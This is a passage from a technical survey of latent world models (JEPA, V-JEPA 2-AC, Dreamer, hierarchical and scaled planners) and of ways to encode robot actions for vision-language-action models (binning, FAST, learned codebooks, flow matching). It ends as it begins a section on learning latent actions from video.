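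AnchorSim averaged 62.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 59.7% for the Mirage-style model and 48.9% for the base model. Most of the improvement over the base model was therefore present without the new loss, and much of it came from a single maze test, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 74.8%. The main comparison doesn't include a text-only model trained on the same examples, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments such a model learned to plan routes nearly as well as Mirage.

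## Predicting the world in latent space and planning with it

The visual latents in the previous section represent a picture that already exists or that a program can draw. A robot also has to predict how a scene will change when the robot moves. A world model is a network that makes such predictions, usually for a proposed action.

One way to build a world model is to train it to predict video pixel by pixel. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which instead predicts a representation of whatever is missing or comes next. The idea is that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can predict, with the exact position of each blade of grass, which it can't. Training on pixels penalises a model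 for every misplaced blade, but a JEPA encoder can omit such details from its representation.

V-JEPA 2 learns from video clips with some patches removed:

L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the damaged clip, y is the complete one, and Δ marks the missing patches. The encoder E turns the damaged clip into vectors, and the predictor P estimates the vectors of the missing patches. The target vectors come from Ē, a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of the predicted and target vectors.

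This predictor gives only one answer, so it can blend equally likely futures, as the squared-error version of the Large Concept Model did with sentences. The encoder could avoid the error by giving all those futures the same vector. That is fine for blades of grass, but not when the robot has to catch a cup that may tip left or right. *VJEPA* (2026), where the V stands for "variational", predicts a probability distribution instead. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, the evidence for it so far is limited to theory and toy experiments.

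### Collapse and its cures

The loss can also fall to zero in a useless way, called representation collapse, where the encoder maps every input to the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way because its targets are fixed.

V-JEPA 2 uses the slow copy to avoid collapse. After each training step, the copy's weights θ̄ move slightly towards the encoder's weights θ:

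θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

If m is 0.99, for example, the copy's weights move 1% of the way towards the encoder's at each update. The error signal doesn't pass through the copy, so the encoder can't lower the loss by pulling the targets towards its predictions. This method makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because collapse would still give a loss of zero.

Another cure makes collapse expensive. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes this version as

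L = ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λ R(E)

where oₖ is the current observation, aₖ is the action and g encodes the action. The penalty R grows as the embeddings depart from a chosen distribution. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), that distribution is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder has no spread at all, so it pays a large penalty. This version needs no slow copy, but the penalty works less well in simple environments with little variety in the data.

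Developers can also train the encoder beforehand and freeze it, which leaves only the predictor to learn.

An encoder that avoids collapse can still be poor for planning. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which the embeddings are well spread out but omit physical information that the planner needs. Also training the encoder on physical quantities improved planning, especially when data were scarce.

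### The same objective for language

LLM-JEPA, which Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proposed in 2025, keeps next-token prediction and adds a JEPA term for pairs of texts that express the same content, such as a program's code and a description of the program. The model predicts the embedding of one text from the embedding of the other, so the method only works with data where such pairs exist. VL-JEPA, a vision-language model from the same year, predicts the embedding of an answer instead of its words. A small decoder turns the embedding into text only when someone needs to read it.

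The largest test of a similar objective in language is the concept-prediction model described earlier. Its concept loss also blocks the error signal from reaching the target. Collapse is less of a danger there because the same network must still predict individual tokens. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* states that the model reached OLMo-3-7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the training text, though its larger size and extra connections probably explain part of the improvement.

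### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

The case for JEPA is easier to test on robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. This video doesn't include the commands that caused the events in it, so the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on robot recordings. They used less than 62 hours from DROID, a dataset of people remotely operating a Franka arm, a common research robot. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts.

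The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, represents each frame as a 16 × 16 grid of vectors. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. To act, the system does the following:

1. It encodes the current camera image as z and a picture of the goal as z_g.
2. It draws several hundred candidate action sequences from bell curves.
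3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the embedding of the scene after the first action, feeds that back in with the next action, and continues to the end of the sequence.
4. It scores the candidate by the distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, where ẑ is the last predicted embedding.
5. It moves the bell curves towards the best candidates and draws again, for ten rounds.
6. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

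Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 cm to the right and the first four draws are −6, 2, 8 and 12 cm. The last two end closest to the goal, so the next draws are centred on their average, 10 cm. The real planner has no measured distance to the goal and compares only embeddings.

Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories whose robots do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions directly, though this one also accepts a goal picture. They had fine-tuned Octo on all of DROID. These are the average success rates:

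| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

For pick-and-place, people divided up the task in advance by also giving the planner two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried camera positions by hand until one worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point.

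They then compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video-generation model they had fine-tuned on DROID. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, about 150 times less time per candidate. Over ten trials per task, Cosmos reached positions 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place. Both models grasped a box 20% of the time.

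This makes latent planning look practical, but it isn't a clean test of LeCun's argument. Cosmos is several times larger, generates each prediction through repeated denoising, and itself works on compressed video instead of raw pixels. As far as Assran and colleagues know, nobody had used it to control a robot before, so it may have been poorly suited to the task.

### Dreamer: practising inside the model

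V-JEPA 2-AC searches for every action while the robot waits. The Dreamer systems use a world model earlier, to train a policy, which is a network that chooses actions directly. The policy practises on trajectories that the world model imagines. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which they trained in three phases:

1. An encoder learns to compress video frames with missing patches into vectors from which a decoder can rebuild the frames. A second network learns to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions.
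2. The model learns from recorded play to predict the player's actions, which gives it a starting policy, and to predict rewards.
3. Starting from recorded moments, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts their results. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected and less likely if they lead to less.

Until an episode ends, the target for the total reward from step t is

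Rₜ = rₜ + γ [(1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the network's estimate of all later reward, and λ sets how much weight each term gets. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. The estimate v lets the policy take account of rewards beyond the end of the imagined trajectory. A further term keeps the policy close to the one learned from recorded play.

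Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, Dreamer 4 starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in four passes. It can therefore sample different futures instead of blending them.

The standard test for this line of work is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find them from scratch without human data. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Dreamer 4 was the first to find them without playing the real game during training. It learned from recordings alone, with a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier VPT agent used. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

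Both Dreamer systems learn their latent spaces by reconstructing images, which JEPA avoids. In DreamerV3, reconstruction contributed more to performance than learning from rewards did. A world model can therefore be useful even when it is trained to reconstruct pixels, although Minecraft's simple graphics may contain less irrelevant detail than images of a real kitchen.

A Dreamer policy acts quickly once trained but needs predicted rewards for its tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC is slower, but it can work toward a new goal image without further training. Assran and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training a policy on the world model's predictions and starting the search from the actions that policy proposes.

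### Tasks that first lead away from the goal

The main objection to latent planning is that it works only over short horizons. Small prediction errors build up when the model uses its own predictions as input, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans. The planner can also get stuck when the robot must first move away from the goal. For example, if the goal picture shows the gripper and a cup on the right, but the cup is now on the left, moving the gripper left to fetch it initially makes the scene look less like the picture.

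*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this by giving V-JEPA 2-AC only the final picture for pick-and-place, and the success rate fell to zero. It then added a second predictor that jumps over longer stretches of time. A learned encoder compresses all the robot's commands during a jump into four numbers, called a "macro-action". An upper planner uses the second predictor to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first predicted embedding becomes the target for the ordinary planner. The upper model predicts two seconds ahead in one step, while the ordinary model needs as many as 16, and its predictions are more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

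The team trained the models on about 130 hours of robot data. They ran 50 trials each for the cup and the box, and 35 for opening and closing drawers. π₀-FAST and π₀.₅ are VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Method | Goal given as | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Picture | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with two levels | Picture | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | Picture | 0% | 0% | 43% |
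| π₀-FAST | Text | 52% | 18% | – |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 68% | 36% | – |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because both use the same lower model and training data. In a simulation where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal 75 steps away, adding a second level to another world model raised its success rate from 17% to 61%. Making the single-level model larger did not produce this gain.

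In *H-JEPA* (2026), LeCun and Balestriero extend the idea to three levels, with more abstract representations at the top. In a simulated maze, success rose from 18% to 73%, and planning took less computation. They also tested plans on real robot videos, but no robot carried out the plans.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tried a bigger model instead. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 types of robot. The prediction error followed

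L(C) = E + A C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the training computation and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the error of the two larger ones. It also showed that the models were already close to the floor E, so further progress probably needs more varied data.

On a real Franka arm, the planner received one goal picture and considered 4,096 candidates per round. Even with the work spread over many GPUs, planning took several seconds. Zholus and colleagues report 30 episodes per task for their models and 50 for the VLAs:

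| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22M | Picture | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 8B | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Scale clearly helped with grasping and lifting. On pick-and-place, the gain from 17% to 27% is three episodes out of 30, and the model with 2 billion parameters did slightly better, at 31%. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating the VLAs as direct baselines. The VLAs' poor results on lifting may come from fine-tuning on DROID, where instructions to "lift" are rare.

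The two-level planner did much better than RoboJEPA on pick-and-place with about a fiftieth of the data. The objects and set-ups differed, and RoboJEPA kept the gripper's orientation fixed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the way a planner searches matters at least as much as the size of its predictor. Training RoboJEPA to predict further ahead also helped. In a simulated task where the arm had to go around an obstacle, larger models trained to predict only two steps ahead were often no better than smaller ones. When the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead, success rose steadily with training computation.

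### What the distance measures

A planner that looks far enough ahead can still choose the wrong outcome, because distance between embeddings is only a rough measure of progress. Suppose the task is to move a cup. The arm covers 40 of the 256 patches in V-JEPA 2-AC's grid, the cup covers four, and each wrong patch adds 1 to the distance. If the arm reaches its final position without the cup, the four patches where the cup should be and the four where it still stands are wrong, so the distance is 8. If the cup is in place but the arm is somewhere else, the distance is 80. The planner would therefore choose the first outcome, even though the cup hasn't moved.

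Zholus and colleagues removed this shortcut in a simulated pushing task where the arm starts and ends in the same position, so the two pictures differ only in the object's position. Models succeeded only when trained with at least about 10²² operations, roughly a hundred times as many as simple reaching required.

Other groups change the representation. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) reshape LeWorldModel's latent space so that distances better reflect the task, and report more successful plans in manipulation and navigation. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as objects instead of patches. On a simulated arm, it succeeded in 86.1% of attempts, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2. With a better predictor, V-JEPA 2.1 reached 58.3%, so the object-based design probably accounts for only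 about half of the gain.

Goal pictures are also inconvenient to make. For RoboJEPA, the experimenters had to stage each finished task before the robot could attempt it, by running a set motion on the robot and placing the object by hand. *PILOT* (2026) avoids this with a video model that generates pictures of the intermediate stages from a written instruction. A learned policy then suggests plausible actions, which narrows the search. The video model and the policy both need fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, so the system loses some of V-JEPA 2-AC's ability to work in a new setting without extra training.

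### Prediction without the search

A robot can benefit from latent prediction without searching for each action. *La-JEPA* (2026) uses it to help train a compact policy. On four real tasks with a Franka arm, this policy had the highest average success among those not pretrained on robot data, and was comparable to π₀.₅, which was. It did best at pushing a T-shaped block, while π₀.₅ did best at a longer task of setting out dishes and cutlery.

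*VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a latent world model to a VLA and trains it partly on videos of people. In ten trials of picking up a banana, VLA-JEPA and π₀.₅ both succeeded about half the time, but they differed more clearly in how they handled mistakes. After a missed grasp, π₀.₅ did not reopen the gripper and try again, because its training demonstrations never showed this. The paper credits the repeated attempts in the videos of people with teaching VLA-JEPA when to try again.

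## Turning robot movement into tokens or continuous outputs

A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC compares hundreds of candidate movements before each step. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) skip this search. Most start from a model trained on images and text, whose output layer can only score tokens. But a robot's motors need precise numbers many times a second, so developers can either turn those numbers into tokens or add a second network that produces them.

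A robot arm might take seven numbers per command, such as six joint angles and the gripper's opening. At 20 commands a second, one second of movement is 7 × 20 = 140 numbers. For a robot with two such arms and 50 commands a second, it is 14 × 50 = 700 numbers. VLAs usually predict a sequence of commands together, as an "action chunk", which keeps the movement consistent and means the large model doesn't have to run for every command.

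### One token per number

RT-2, a Google model from 2023, and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, use the simplest encoding, which divides the range of each number into equal bins, usually 256, and gives each bin a token. If the range is −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.0078 wide. A command of 0.30 falls into bin 166 and decodes to the middle of that bin, 0.301. The rounding error is tiny, but the 140 numbers still take 140 tokens.

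A worse problem than length, identified in *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), is that at high control rates each token is almost a copy of an earlier one. Suppose a joint moves steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 in one second, crossing 128 bins. At 5 commands a second, it crosses about 26 bins between commands, but at 50 it crosses only two or three. A joint that moves a tenth as far crosses about 13 bins in 50 commands, so nearly three quarters of its tokens repeat the previous one. A model can then reach a low training loss by copying earlier tokens, without learning where the arm should go.

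One experiment isolated this effect by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points and varying only the number of samples per curve, from 25 to 800. With bins, the error rose steeply as the samples got closer together, until the model just repeated the first value.

### FAST: describe the shape of the movement

FAST removes the repetition before training. It rescales each number to a standard range and then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use, to rewrite each joint's movement as a sum of cosine waves. For a movement of H steps, the weight of wave k is

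Cₖ = sₖ Σ xₙ cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2H)

where xₙ is the value at step n, counting from 0. The factor sₖ is √(1/H) for wave 0 and √(2/H) for the others. FAST multiplies the weights by 10 and rounds them. Here is a joint that moves from 0 to 0.7 in four steps:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at each step | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight of each wave | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Times 10, rounded | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
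| Decoded value at each step | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Wave 0 is flat and captures the average position, while wave 1 captures the overall rise. The faster waves' weights are so small that they round to zero.

In a real chunk, most of the 140 rounded weights are zero. FAST lists the slowest waves of all the joints first, so the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details. Byte pair encoding, the merging procedure from text tokenizers, then turns frequent runs, including strings of zeros, into single tokens. These are the average token counts for one second of movement:

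| Robot data | Numbers per command | Commands per second | Bins | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm across most control rates, which suggests that the number of tokens reflects the complexity of the movement rather than the sampling rate.

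On real robots, Pertsch and colleagues found that models trained with bins made no progress at clearing a table or folding shirts, while models trained with FAST learned both. FAST without the merging step performed worse than the full version but better than bins, so the cosine transform helps by itself. The researchers also trained a model on DROID and tested it in an unfamiliar setting, with 44 trials across 16 tasks. It could follow written instructions there without fine-tuning, which no earlier model trained on DROID had been shown to do.

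Bins do much better when chunks are short. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) compared codes on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one arm, using ten-step chunks that take 70 tokens in bins. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model three times with each code, for 30,000 steps each time, and ran 2,000 trials per model. The success rate was 89.5% with bins and 92.4% with FAST. With a sixteenth of the demonstrations, bins were slightly ahead, at 37.8% to 34.4%. The case for FAST is therefore strongest when control is fast and chunks are long.

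### Several token sequences for one movement

FAST's merged tokens can represent exactly the same movement in more than one way. For example, a run of three zeros might be one token, or a token for two zeros followed by a token for one. Training normally treats only one of these versions as correct, so a model trained on few demonstrations may memorise arbitrary token boundaries.

TOAST draws a different split each time the model trains on a chunk. It uses a vocabulary that assigns each token a probability, finds up to 64 likely splits, and chooses split i with probability

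P(tᵢ)^α / Σ P(tⱼ)^α

If two splits have probabilities of 90% and 10%, an α of 0.5 changes them to 75% and 25%. On LIBERO, this raised the success rate from 36.0% to 42.8% with a sixteenth of the data, but only from 90.9% to 91.4% with all of it.

The gain was larger on a real Franka arm. Shirai and colleagues collected 60 to 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks, including putting groceries in a bag and an object in a drawer. They trained three models per method and ran each one 30 times on each task, for 360 trials per method. TOAST succeeded in 50.8% of trials, compared with 35.0% for the same code with fixed splits. Because the model, data and movements were identical, this is unusually clean evidence that the choice of training targets matters, even among targets that describe the same action.

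### Learned codebooks

A neural network can also learn the code. An encoder compresses the chunk A into a few vectors Z, vector quantisation turns these into codebook entries e, and a decoder rebuilds the chunk as Â. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, write the usual training loss as

L = ‖A − Â‖² + ‖sg[Z] − e‖² + ‖Z − sg[e]‖²

where sg means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the rebuilt movement accurate, the second moves codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and the third keeps those vectors close to the entries.

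Much of the research on these codes is about reducing reconstruction error. *M²Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) splits each vector into segments with separate codebooks, as ConceptLM does. Four codebooks of 256 entries can together represent 256⁴ (about 4 billion) vectors, compared with 1,024 for a single codebook of 1,024 entries. The drawback is that the model must make four 8-bit choices per vector instead of one 10-bit choice. On simulated two-arm movements, the average error was 0.0024 for M²Tok, 0.0032 for an earlier learned code called VQ-VLA and 0.0055 for FAST.

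Xu and colleagues argue that lower error leads directly to more successful robots. Other work from 2026 suggests that a code can be accurate enough and still be hard to learn from.

### Similar moments should get similar codes

Dong and colleagues measure the "overlap rate", the share of tokens that neighbouring chunks of movement have in common. They measure it because two camera images taken a moment apart look almost the same, and so do the movements that follow them. If the two chunks have completely different codes, the VLA has to learn very different outputs for nearly the same input. High overlap between chunks is different from the redundancy that harms bins, which occurs inside a single chunk and lets the model copy its own earlier output.

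They made three codes with overlap rates of 26%, 40% and 70% and used them to train a small VLA on one group of LIBERO tasks. The model consistently learned faster and finished with better results when the overlap was higher. After 500 training steps, the model using the code with 70% overlap succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 8.2% for an ordinary learned code and 2% for FAST.

The finished ActionCodec follows three other principles as well:

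- It uses a small budget of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, because larger budgets made the VLA more prone to overfitting.
- Extra training terms pull the code for a chunk towards the codes for neighbouring chunks and towards the written instruction.
- Its encoder computes each token from the movement without looking at the other tokens, so one wrong prediction does less damage to the rest.

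Dong and colleagues then compared codes in the same 2.2-billion-parameter model, with 2,000 LIBERO trials for each after 30,000 training steps:

| Code | Steps per chunk | Tokens | Overlap | Time per chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 8 | 56 | 38% | 2.6 s | 53.4% |
| Bins | 20 | 140 | 39% | 4.9 s | 3.5% |
| MiniVLA's learned code | 8 | 7 | 40% | 0.7 s | 82.6% |
| FAST | 20 | 24 | 19% | 1.5 s | 90.6% |
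| ActionCodec | 20 | 16 | 72% | 0.9 s | 95.5% |

The two rows for bins fit the argument about redundancy, since the longer chunk is nearly useless. FAST does well despite having the lowest overlap in the table, so overlap can't fully explain the results. Overlap may mostly affect how fast the model learns. After 5,000 training steps, ActionCodec had reached 89.5% success and FAST 38.6%, but the gap had mostly closed by the end of training. Reconstruction accuracy mattered surprisingly little. Extra codebooks reduced ActionCodec's reconstruction error but raised success only from 95.2% to 95.5%.

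### Preserving physical distance

*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) points out that small errors can still erase the adjustments that make a movement succeed. Suppose a robot reaches 10.0 cm for one cup and 10.4 cm for another slightly further away. A code that rebuilds these movements as 10.3 and 10.1 cm is off by only 3 mm each time, but the robot now reaches less far for the more distant cup.

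Physical rank consistency measures whether each movement chunk's 32 nearest neighbours stay in the same order of distance after encoding and decoding. The distance combines position, rotation and gripper opening, and a score of 1 means that the order is unchanged. Across 55 combinations of code and benchmark, this score correlated more strongly with success (0.68) than reconstruction accuracy did (0.54).

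ActionPiece trains the codebook to keep the order. For each chunk, training picks a physically near chunk and a far one and adds the term

L_rank = log(1 + exp(D_near − D_far + 0.1))

where D is the distance between learned representations. The loss is small only if the near chunk is also near in the representation. A similar term applies to the probabilities of choosing each codebook entry.

Lian and colleagues tested six codes in the same 4-billion-parameter model. They trained on LIBERO, then ran 2,000 trials on LIBERO and 10,030 on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions.

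| Code | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 86.1% | 60.7% |
| Standard learned code | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| FASTerVQ | 91.3% | 62.6% |
| FAST | 92.1% | 64.3% |
| ActionCodec | 93.7% | 64.2% |
| ActionPiece | 94.8% | 68.8% |

ActionPiece differs from the standard learned code only in its two added terms, so its 8.4-point gain on LIBERO-Plus is good evidence that they help, although each score comes from a single training run. ActionCodec's advantage over FAST is much smaller here than in its own paper, and it disappears on LIBERO-Plus.

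### Aligning codes with language

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of loss, that of information about the verb in an instruction. Verbs such as "push", "turn" and "flip" describe how an arm moves as well as the result. On BridgeData V2, a classifier could recover 1.26 bits of information about the verb from the original movements, and less after the movements were encoded with bins, FAST or a learned code. Stronger compression generally lost more of this information.

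Their code, SALT, adds a language test to the training of the codebook. A frozen language model receives the code vectors for a whole recording and has to produce the written instruction:

L = L_reconstruction + L_codebook + λ L_instruction

The error signal passes through the language model to the codebook without changing the language model itself. Movements with similar descriptions therefore tend to get similar codes. One code meant "flip" 98% of the time. Another covered both "turn" and "lever vertical to front", an instruction that describes the same action without using the word "turn".

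Li and colleagues compared three codes in a VLA built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, training each version for 15,000 steps. Each code used about seven tokens to represent a chunk of eight movement steps. They tested each version on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator built to resemble real robot set-ups, with 24 trials per task.

| Code | Reconstruction error | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate | Stack blocks | Aubergine in basket | Average |
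|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.113 | 54.2% | 29.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| VQ-VAE | 0.080 | 58.3% | 45.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| SALT | 0.088 | 75.0% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 71.9% |

VQ-VAE is SALT's learned code without the language term. It reconstructs movements slightly more accurately than SALT, but its success rate is 29 points lower. This is the clearest evidence here that optimising reconstruction error alone is a mistake. The difference is too large to be chance variation across 96 trials, though a second training run might give a different figure.

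The evidence that verbs are the reason is weaker. The four tasks involve only putting and stacking, and SALT's tokens identified verbs only slightly better than VQ-VAE's (39.1 versus 37.3 out of 100). The language term may instead help by making the codes more regular and so easier to predict. The test also puts FAST at a disadvantage, because FAST normally uses about 20 tokens for only five steps of this data.

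### Flow matching: output the numbers directly

π₀, the predecessor of π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, avoids codes altogether. According to *π₀* (2024), it attaches an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to a vision-language model, for 3.3 billion in total, and trains the expert with flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method described earlier.

Suppose the correct command is a = 0.6. Training draws a random number, say ω = −1.0, and mixes the two:

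a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

With τ = 0.25, the mixture is −0.6. The expert receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ω − a, which is −1.6:

L = ‖(ω − a) − f(a_τ, context)‖²

To produce an action, the expert starts from noise and takes ten steps, subtracting a tenth of the predicted difference at each one. If a number starts at −1.0 and the predicted difference is always −1.6, each step adds 0.16 and the number ends at 0.6. All the numbers in the chunk change together, and none is rounded to a bin. If the robot passes an obstacle on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, different starting noise can lead to either route rather than their average.

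π₀ produces one second of movement in about 100 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. π₀-FAST, the version that writes FAST tokens, needs about 750, because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one at a time and each passes through the whole language model. Predicting several codes at once, as *FASTer* (2025) does, shortens the wait. ActionCodec also improved with this kind of decoding, from 95.5% to 97.4% on LIBERO.

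Tokens have the advantage over continuous outputs in training. Pertsch and colleagues trained π₀-FAST, which outputs tokens, and π₀, which produces continuous outputs, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. π₀-FAST matched π₀ across the tasks, including folding laundry, with a fifth of the computing time. On datasets of less than 50 hours, the two performed about equally. In the DROID tests, π₀ often failed to follow the instruction.

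### Train on tokens, act without them

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace π₀'s slow learning to the new action expert, which starts with random weights. Its early error signals disturb what the vision-language model already knows. In one test, they told a robot running π₀ to put a spoon in a bin, but it picked up a piece of rubbish.

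Their remedy trains both outputs together:

L = L_tokens + α ‖(ω − a) − f(a_τ, context)‖²

The large model learns to predict FAST tokens, along with ordinary image and text data. The action expert can read the large model's hidden states through attention, but its error signal doesn't change the large model. A mask also keeps the tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other. When the robot acts, only the expert produces the movement, so the robot doesn't have to wait for tokens. π₀.₅ does something similar in two stages, starting with tokens and adding the expert later.

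On a real table-clearing task, π₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as the hybrid. π₀-FAST learned as quickly as the hybrid but took twice as long to clear the table. On real DROID tasks, scored by progress, the hybrid got 0.55, π₀ 0.49 and π₀-FAST 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so their ranking on that test is unclear. The combined training uses about 20% more computation per step.

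The tokens help even though the robot never executes them. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with bins in the training loss, the hybrid did worse than with FAST but better than with continuous training alone. When they froze the large model, the system scored 0%, so the large model needs some training on movement.

A simulator waits while the model computes, so switching to a continuous output has less benefit there. Dong and colleagues built a hybrid of this type with ActionCodec, and it scored 94.3% on LIBERO, slightly below the 95.5% for writing the tokens directly.

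### Code, model or data?

In headline comparisons, gains attributed to a code can come from elsewhere. ActionCodec learned its codebook from several robot datasets, with a small learned vector for each type of robot. Without these two additions it scored 92.0% on LIBERO, so most of its lead over FAST's 90.6% seems to depend on the extra data. Similarly, on a real xArm robot picking up vegetables, ActionCodec succeeded 82.5% of the time with this pretraining and 74.1% without it, while π₀ reached 75.0% and π₀-FAST 72.5%. With ActionCodec, a VLA of only 256 million parameters still reached 92.3% on LIBERO, so model size mattered less than one might expect.

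*SA-VLA* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) decodes each token differently depending on the arm's current position. A small network computes a scale w from the joint angles, and the movement is divided by w before encoding and multiplied by w after decoding. A code for "move 2 units" therefore produces 1 unit when w is 0.5. Over 1,200 simulated two-arm trials, SA-VLA succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier code. The same design without the position input reached 51%, so that input accounts for about five of the 27 points gained. It added 13 points when the model predicted all its tokens at once. On a real robot, with 20 trials on each of three tasks and no real-world training data, SA-VLA succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the best earlier code.

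Scores for the same model can differ between laboratories by as much as the effects under study. On the same four SimplerEnv tasks, Dong and colleagues list π₀ at 67.9% and Lian and colleagues at 53.1%. Comparisons within one laboratory, with the model and data held fixed, are therefore much more useful than rankings that combine results from different laboratories. By that standard, SALT and ActionPiece have the best evidence that the structure of a learned code matters, but both have been tested only in simulation. TOAST has the best evidence from a real robot, and it changes only which tokens the model trains on.

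## Learning movement codes from video and from the body

The codes in the previous section compress recorded commands, which people collect by operating robots. There is far more video of people opening drawers and picking up cups, but it contains no commands. A latent action is a code for what changed between two video frames, and a model can learn it from video alone. Physiologists have looked for similar codes in the body, and the best-known candidates are muscle synergies, groups of muscles that tend to contract together.

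### How a narrow code comes to describe movement

LAPO, the method introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), set the pattern for later work. In its simplest form, it trains two networks together on pairs of frames, o and o′:

z = I(o, o′)

ô′ = F(o, z)

L = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

The inverse model I receives both frames and outputs the code z. The forward model F receives only the first frame and z, and predicts the second frame.

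The inverse model could copy the whole second frame into z instead of encoding the movement, so LAPO limits z with vector quantisation. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail with 100 positions, and between frames it moves one position left, one position right or not at all. With 100 codes, the inverse model could pass on the new position, and code 57 would mean "the gripper is at 57". With only three codes, the best it can do is use them for "left", "right" and "stay", and the forward model works out the new position from the first frame.

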